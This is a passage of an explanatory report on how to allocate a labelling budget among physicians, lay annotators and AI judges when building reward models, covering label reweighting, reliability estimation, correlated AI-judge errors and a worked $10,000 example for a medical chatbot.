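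Liu and colleagues later repeated the reversal on a much larger scale and tested the result on seven benchmarks, some of which have objectively correct answers. They took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added them to the 26 million they had kept. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This is stronger evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong, because a model can't do well on mathematics or code just by matching popular preferences. It also shows that wrong labels can be reversed and used if they can be identified reliably, so the money spent on them isn't entirely wasted.

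### The same annotators with better tools

The same paper includes the most useful experiment for a developer deciding how to spend money on judges. Liu and colleagues had one group of annotators judge three similar sets of existing pairs, each in a different way. With the first set, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. With the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the task, including the qualities a good answer should have. With the third, they followed a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other AI tools, but they made the final decision themselves.

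| Information and tools | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes on the task | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the annotators started, reward models trained on the three sets had scores that differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is well outside that range. Since the annotators were the same, their credentials can't explain the difference. Practice may explain part of it if they used the full protocol last.

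The annotators had AI help, so the improvement could also come from the AI's judgement, though another test in the paper makes this less likely. When language models checked the pairs without people, the score rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people checked them with AI help. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already checked added another 0.9 points.

The gain per dollar is smaller than the gain per label, because looking things up takes time. If the full protocol tripled the time per pair, the price of a label from a lay judge on Prolific would rise from $1.43 to about $4.30, still less than a third of the $14 for a physician's label. A developer should probably try lay judges with a search engine and a strict protocol before paying for physicians, and then test both groups on pairs with known answers.

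### Letting a small trusted set decide what counts

Driss and colleagues weight labels instead of deleting or reversing them, and adjust the weights to improve results on a small, trusted set of pairs. They first train the reward model with all labels weighted equally. They then calculate how a slight change in each weight would have affected the model's loss on the trusted set, raise the weights of helpful labels, lower those of harmful ones and train again.

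One trusted set contained mathematics, science and coding pairs from HelpSteer3 and another public dataset, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic correctness checks. A reward model trained on 155,577 ordinary Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on held-out pairs of this kind. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, so training on the votes had helped very little with these questions. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the preferred answer from 51.5% to 57.3%.

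The weak starting point shows that many general votes are a poor substitute for relevant labels. It isn't a fair measure of the voters' ability, because Arena's visitors mostly asked about other things, the reward model had only half a billion parameters, and the loss penalises overconfidence as well as wrong choices.

Driss and colleagues combined 33,000 Arena votes with trusted mathematics, science and coding pairs, and varied how they used the trusted pairs. For each number of trusted pairs they tried, they got the best result by reserving 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. Weights learned on a small model also improved reward models with up to seven billion parameters, so a developer can do the computationally intensive step once, on a small model.

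The method also dealt with two cheap sources of bad labels:

- Votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users made the reward model worse, especially when there were few human votes to outweigh them. Learned weights repaired the damage in almost every case.
- With equal weights, 45,000 human votes produced a better reward model than 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and combining the two was no better than using the human votes alone. With learned weights, the combination did best.

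A model trained on people's votes has an advantage in predicting other people's preferences, so the comparison with Gemini doesn't prove that Gemini judged worse. Four of the paper's seven authors have ties to Arena, which benefits if noisy votes turn out to be valuable.

The weights can be zero but not negative, so the method can discard a wrong label but can't reverse it. If every lay judge preferred the wrong answer about warfarin, no weighting of their labels would teach the reward model the right one. The trusted set also needs to be free of the errors the developer wants to remove, because the method gives more weight to labels that reproduce any errors in that set.

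### Expert and lay labels of the same pairs

None of these experiments isolates the effect of expertise. Liu and colleagues changed what the judges could see and use, Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Driss and colleagues changed the weights. Jha had expert and crowd labels for the same pairs in MultiPref but didn't train reward models on them.

MultiPref would make such a test fairly cheap. A researcher could train one reward model on the experts' labels of its 10,461 pairs and another on the crowdworkers' labels, using the same base model and settings. Shen and colleagues found that about 10,000 examples gave most of a dataset's benefit on RewardBench, so MultiPref is large enough to be informative. A third reward model could train on as many crowd labels of new pairs as the experts' fees would have bought, which would show whether more labels can make up for any difference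 in quality.

If experts or crowd workers labeled the test pairs, the test would favor the reward model trained on labels from the same group. Pairs with answers that someone can check, such as drug interactions or working code, avoid this problem. If the two reward models chose different answers on 10% of the test pairs, about 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in accuracy.

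## Dividing a budget among experts, lay people and AI judges

A developer can split a budget among several pools of judges. Cheap labels tend to be the better purchase when the budget is small and accurate labels when it is large, while a mixture works best for budgets in between. AI judges have lowered the price of a cheap label to less than a cent, so a developer now mainly has to decide which pairs still need a human judge and whether that judge should be an expert.

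### A mixture of weak and good labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, then looked for the best way to divide budgets of different sizes between the two. Each label was one of two possible answers to a question, on subjects such as science and everyday social situations. For each division, they trained the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

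With $64 or less, the model did best when the whole budget went on weak labels. With $256 to $512 it did best on a mixture, and from $1,024 on good labels alone. Weak labels are right more often than not, so at first ten of them improve the model more than one good label does. Once the model has learned nearly all it can from weak labels, spending the next dollar on good labels improves it more. The crossover budget for experts and lay judges follows the same pattern, but has no middle range because it only compares spending everything on experts with spending everything on lay judges.

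The table gives the best average accuracy on three of the tasks. The last column follows from the two prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The weak labels that made up the 30% at $1,025 cost only about $40, so almost all of the budget went on good labels, despite the apparent conflict with the $1,024 threshold.

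Mallen and Belrose improved accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75% without extra labels by putting two worked examples in front of each question, even though the examples were only weakly labeled. At $257, they bought good labels only for the questions on which the model was least certain after training on weak labels. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, which could be chance. Larger models needed fewer good labels, so a developer with a large model should probably move to good labels at a smaller budget.

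A small language model, not lay people, produced the weak labels. It was trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost $8,000 at the experiment's own prices, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The experiment therefore shows how to use weak labels once a cheap source of them exists. It also used questions with right answers rather than preference comparisons. The order of the three ranges probably applies to preference data too, but the dollar thresholds almost certainly don't.

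A later experiment found that a large set of cheap AI labels can still be less useful than a much smaller set of human labels. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared 1,497 human labels with labels from a language model. Four classifiers had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher when trained on the human labels than when trained on the same number of AI labels. Increasing the number of AI labels to 11,451, more than seven times as many, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The AI labels cost less than $0.70 in total, so a larger budget would have helped only if it was spent on human labels.

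In Liu and colleagues' Skywork project, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked preference pairs over about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The checked pairs made up only a couple of percent of the final training data but, the researchers report, produced most of the improvement. The project resembles the middle range in Mallen and Belrose's experiment in combining a small amount of careful work with a large amount of cheap work.

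The two kinds of label can also answer different questions. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for dividing a budget between correct answers and preferences between AI outputs. The method learns from the data which kind to buy.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The best way to divide a budget depends on the judges' error rates, but a developer often has no answer key for measuring them. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a procedure that estimates each judge's reliability from the labels alone. It relies on careful judges agreeing with one another more often than they agree with careless ones. The full version estimates separately how often a judge errs when A is right and when B is right. The example below uses one accuracy per judge and assumes beforehand that A and B are equally likely to be right.

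Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the same 20 pairs. All three agree on 12 pairs. Carla is outvoted on five, Ben on two and Ana on one.

1. Treat the majority's choice on each pair as right for now. Ana matches it on 19 pairs (95%), Ben on 18 (90%) and Carla on 15 (75%).
2. Use these accuracies to weigh the votes. On the pair where Ana is alone, the odds that Ben and Carla are right are

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.75}{0.25} \div \frac{0.95}{0.05} = \frac{27}{19} \approx 1.4$$

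which is a probability of about 59%.

3. Calculate the accuracies again, counting each label by its probability of being right. Ana now gets credit for 0.41 of a correct label on that pair instead of none. The new accuracies are 95.2% for Ana, 88.8% for Ben and 71.9% for Carla.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 98% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 71% for Carla.

At these values, Ana's choice on the disputed pair has a 79% chance of being right, so her vote outweighs the other two. But with only 20 pairs, the result is fragile. If Ana had been alone on two pairs and Ben on one, they would have swapped places.

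Shared errors are a more serious problem, because the procedure can't distinguish them from accuracy. Suppose a pharmacist who is always right labels the same pairs as two lay judges who tend to prefer the warmer answer. Each lay judge is right on 60% of the pairs, and the two agree on 90%. The procedure would estimate the lay judges' accuracy at about 95% and the pharmacist's at 61%.

Something similar can happen with AI judges, whose mistakes overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the Dawid-Skene procedure to a panel of nine language models. On one of four sets of items, the procedure was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another set, it was slightly more accurate than the majority vote, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%.

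The procedure also needs several judges to label the same pair, but training usually benefits most from one label per pair. A developer can have several judges label each pair in a small part of the data and one judge label each remaining pair.

### Test questions and expert review

Hidden test pairs with known answers measure reliability more directly, and if the answers come from outside the pool, they can also reveal errors that the whole pool shares. Suppose two physicians label 100 test pairs and a third settles any disagreements. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the test set needs about 218 labels, which cost about $3,100 at the earlier price of $14.25 each. The developer can then use the same answers to test every lay judge.

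A test of 20 pairs per person is enough to catch many people who guess, but too short to rank the careful ones.

Expert review sends a pair to an expensive judge only when cheaper judges disagree. Suppose two lay judges, each right 70% of the time, label every pair and a physician settles their disagreements. If their mistakes are independent, the lay judges disagree on 42% of pairs. The final labels are 87% accurate and cost about $8.85 each, compared with 90% accuracy and $14.25 per label for a physician alone. When a developer can collect more pairs, single lay labels still give more information per dollar, so expert review suits jobs in which each label has to be right.

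The physician never sees the 9% of pairs on which both lay judges are wrong. If the lay judges always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the labels would stay at 70% accuracy. A developer should therefore also send the physician a random sample of the pairs on which the lay judges agree.

Several newer methods replace lay judges with an AI judge. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one language model labels everything, another flags labels that may be wrong, and people review the flagged ones. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) combines cheap labels with expert ones so that the overall error is small with high probability. *HyPAC* (2026) divides items among sources with different prices and accuracies, and looks for the cheapest division that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Such guarantees are only as reliable as the expert labels treated as correct, which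 matters in fields like medicine, where experts often disagree.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who knows something about each judge can also decide whom to ask about each pair. Most research on this choice uses the Boltzmann model, the same formula used for the simulated judges described earlier. It multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores by the judge's reliability, $\beta$. A judge with a $\beta$ of 0 picks at random, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and a judge with a very high $\beta$ almost always picks the better answer. If answer A scores 1 point higher, a lay judge who is right 70% of the time has a $\beta$ of 0.85, and a physician who is right 90% of the time has a $\beta$ of 2.2. If A scores 3 points higher, the lay judge is right 93% of the time and the physician 99.9%.

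The model assumes that judges make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality between two answers grows. This is reasonable for two similar answers about warfarin, but not when one answer is warm and dangerous and the other is curt and correct. If most lay judges prefer the dangerous answer, no positive value of $\beta$ fits their choices.

A judge's reliability also varies by subject. A pharmacist, for example, may know a lot about drug interactions and little about tax. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let each judge's $\beta$ vary between comparisons. They simulated four judges with different specialties and used their preferences to train programs to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk.

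| How the program chose a judge | Pole, final score | Walking, final score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert judge for each comparison | 756 | 890 |

The scores are averages of only five runs, and the pole scores varied a lot between runs, so the walking result is more reliable. Some comparisons fell outside every judge's specialty, and the program could partly avoid these by comparing similar situations. The researchers also gave the program each judge's specialties in advance, which a developer wouldn't normally know. *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise on each task while training a language model on the labels, so that labels from less expert annotators have less influence.

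Because labels cost money, one is worth buying only if it might change what the developer does. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, formalised this as the Hidden Utility Bandit. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In this version, the program at each step either picks an option and receives a payoff it never sees, or pays a judge to compare two items. A chatbot developer, for example, would either answer a user with one of several versions of the chatbot or pay someone to compare two answers.

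The active teacher selection algorithm tracks how likely different payoffs are, simulates possible sequences of future steps, and takes the step with the highest expected total payoff. It therefore tends to pay for a judge when the reply could affect later choices. If one version of the chatbot is already far ahead, another physician's label probably isn't worth $14.

Freedman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated student who wanted relevant research papers. The algorithm could recommend one of three conferences or ask one of three professors which kind of paper was more relevant. Over 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, it earned more reward than methods that collected all their feedback first. Part of this advantage came from its ability to choose which professor to ask. The other methods always asked the middle professor, whose $\beta$ was 0.01. Even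 when one kind of paper scored 8 for relevance and the other 1, that professor would pick the better one only 52% of the time. When the researchers had the algorithm consult a random professor instead, it usually failed to find the best conference.

They also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "judges" were COVID-19 tests with different prices and accuracies. Active selection was the only method that both found the best vaccine and reduced infections. A method that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average, probably because it spent nothing on tests, but it didn't find the best vaccine.

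None of these experiments involved human judges. The closest test on real preferences, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), was of methods for choosing which questions to ask. The paper mostly used simulated labels, and choosing questions actively often helped on those. On real labels from a crowd, no method did better by choosing its questions than by picking them at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd held several different views, which their methods couldn't represent. Before relying on a method for choosing judges, a developer should therefore compare it with random assignment.

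### When a less reliable judge is more informative

An unreliable judge can be more useful than a reliable one, even at the same price, because how often it makes mistakes depends on how close two answers are. Suppose a developer knows that answer A is better but not whether it leads by 0.5 or by 2. A judge with a $\beta$ of 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the developer learns almost nothing about the gap from its choices. A judge with a $\beta$ of 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. A few dozen labels from that judge would usually be enough to tell which gap is right.

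Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, worked out when it is better to ask a less reliable judge than a more reliable one. The more reliable judge is better when either answer is equally likely to be the better one, or when the developer knows very little about the gap in quality between them. The less reliable judge becomes better when the developer is fairly sure which answer is better but not by how much.

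They then simulated 21 judges, with values of $\beta$ from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. One program always queried the most reliable judge. Another selected the judge predicted to reduce its error most, and its estimates of people's tastes were more accurate than the first program's over 100 questions. It started with reliable judges to identify which features people liked, then moved to less reliable ones to estimate how much people liked those features.

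This is a weaker argument for lay judges than it seems. When the order is known, the Boltzmann formula implies that a label's information about the gap is proportional to

$$q(1-q)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]^2$$

where $q$ is the judge's accuracy on that pair. This reaches its maximum at an accuracy of about 92%. A lay judge who is right 70% of the time provides about three times as much information as a judge who is right 99.9% of the time, but only about a third as much as a physician who is right 90% of the time. Physicians who make mistakes as often as those in the examples are therefore still more informative per label, although lay judges can be better value at a tenth of the price.

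The calculation also assumes that the developer knows every judge's $\beta$ and that all the judges apply the same standard. If lay judges often pick B because it is warmer, the formula treats their choices as evidence that A and B are close. Asking reliable judges how much better A is would be a simpler way to estimate the gap.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

A developer can easily afford a panel of AI judges, since the AI labels in the cybersecurity experiment cost less than a hundredth of a cent each. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI verdict on a pair adds much less information than a second independent opinion would.

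Kohli measured the overlap with nine models from seven developers. On 1,000 items from each of three sets, the models judged how one statement related to another, such as whether it followed from it or contradicted it. The majority choice of 100 people counted as correct. The number of effective votes in a panel of $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. On the main set it was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

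The result was similar on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of these pairs and the best single model on 95.5%, though identifying that model would require an answer key. Using models from different developers hardly helped. On the main set, two models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for two from the same developer. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike.

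Agreement within such a panel is therefore only weak evidence that the judges are right. On the main set, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This somewhat overstates the value of the human labels, because the "correct" answers were the majority choices of the same crowd, so a mistake shared by most of the crowd would have counted as correct.

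Newer and larger panels haven't solved the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same kinds of tasks and found that the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when measured by right-or-wrong mistakes. They also measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people. By that measure, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and adding more models of the same kind would have raised this to about four at most.

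Choosing the members of an AI judge panel well helps more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the panels' answers became more varied. These gains are small, so a developer who already has one good AI judge will usually get more from human labels than from a large panel.

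### Checking an AI judge against the people it replaces

A developer should compare an AI judge with the people whose labels it will replace, because agreement with one group doesn't guarantee agreement with another. The AI judges in Jha's study, for example, agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. A test against Arena votes could therefore support using an AI judge to predict what Arena visitors like, but not to replace pharmacists on questions about drug safety.

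An AI judge doesn't need to agree perfectly with people to replace them, because people in the same pool disagree with each other too. Two physicians who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of pairs. An AI judge that agrees with a physician on 82% of pairs therefore does as well as a second physician would, but one that agrees on only 65% isn't ready to replace a physician.

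An AI judge's scores can also make human labels more informative without replacing them. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simple method for estimating how often people prefer one system to another. An AI judge scores every pair, and the developer sorts the pairs into about ten groups by score. People then label a random sample from each group, sized in proportion to the group, and the developer averages the labels. The AI scores affect only which pairs people see, so a biased AI judge can't bias the estimate.

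Suppose an AI judge sorts pairs into two equal groups. People would prefer the new chatbot on 80% of the pairs in one group and 30% in the other, or 55% overall. With 100 labels from a simple random sample, the standard error is about 5.0 percentage points. With 50 labels from each group, it is 4.3 points, which a simple random sample would need about 134 labels to match. If the AI scores were useless, both groups would be at 55%, and the developer would lose only the cost of the scores.

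Liu, Zou and colleagues used existing human labels, including Arena votes, to test buying fewer human labels where the AI judge is confident. This sometimes reduced the error but could also increase it, because the AI judge can be confident about pairs on which people are divided, and those pairs need more labels. Using the AI judge's scores to correct the human average was safer but reduced the squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in their main tests.

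### A worked allocation of $10,000

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to label 2,000 pairs of answers to train a medical chatbot's reward model. Half the prompts are factual, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and half are about style, such as how to word an appointment reminder for a nervous patient.

A physician's label costs $14.25, a lay label $1.43 and an AI verdict one cent. On the factual pairs, physicians are right 90% of the time and lay judges 70%. The AI judges every pair in both orders. Its verdict changes with the order on a quarter of the factual pairs, near the low end of what Jha measured. When its verdict stays the same, it is right on 88% of the factual pairs. The accuracy figures are assumptions that the developer would need to test.

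The developer pays physicians mainly to find and correct errors that the AI judge is likely to repeat. An AI judge that misjudges one answer about blood thinners, for example, will probably misjudge similar ones. If every mistake were independent, physicians would be a waste of money, because by the exchange rate a dollar spent on the AI judge buys as much information as 22 perfect labels, while a dollar spent on physicians buys as much as 0.04.

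| Task | Judges | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factual pairs, in both orders | AI judge | 2,000 | $20 |
| The 250 factual pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Physicians | 250 | $3,563 |
| A random sample of the other 750 | Physicians | 200 | $2,850 |
| Disagreements in that sample | A second physician | about 39 | $556 |
| All style pairs | Lay judges | 1,000 | $1,430 |
| A random sample of style pairs, for a second opinion | Other lay judges | 200 | $286 |
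| All style pairs, in both orders | AI judge | 2,000 | $20 |
| Reserve | – | – | $1,275 |

The second physician is worth the money because the first will sometimes be wrong. At the assumed error rates, a physician and the AI judge disagree on about 20% of the sampled pairs, and the AI judge is right in 45% of those cases.

If mistakes are independent, about 90% of the final factual labels will be right. Buying one physician label for every factual pair would give the same accuracy for $14,250 instead of about $7,000. The 90% estimate is too high if the pairs that confuse the AI judge are also hard for physicians. If a test shows that lay judges with a drug reference and a strict protocol are accurate enough, the developer could try them on those 250 pairs for about $1,075, at $4.30 a label.

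The random sample also tests the AI judge's assumed accuracy. If the judge were right on 80% of its consistent verdicts instead of 88%, physicians would disagree with it on 26% of the sampled pairs instead of 20%. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about three points, so the developer would have a reasonable chance of noticing the difference but couldn't be sure. Sorting the disagreements by topic may reveal more. If most of them concern drug interactions, the reserve pays for 89 more physician labels on that topic.

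For the style pairs, the developer should recruit lay judges who resemble the chatbot's users. The second opinions show how often two such people agree. If they agree on 65% of pairs and the AI judge matches them about as often, it can probably label most of the next batch. If it matches them much less often, the developer should keep paying people.

With a smaller budget, the developer would rely more on cheap labels. For $1,000, it could run the AI judge on everything for $40, have physicians check 40 factual pairs for $570, and buy 270 lay labels on style for $386. Forty checks would be enough to detect an AI judge that is wrong half the time, but not one that is wrong 20% of the time. With $20,000, the developer could afford a physician's label on every factual pair.

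If a prompt belongs in both halves, physicians could first remove any answer with a dangerous mistake, and lay judges could then choose among the remaining answers.
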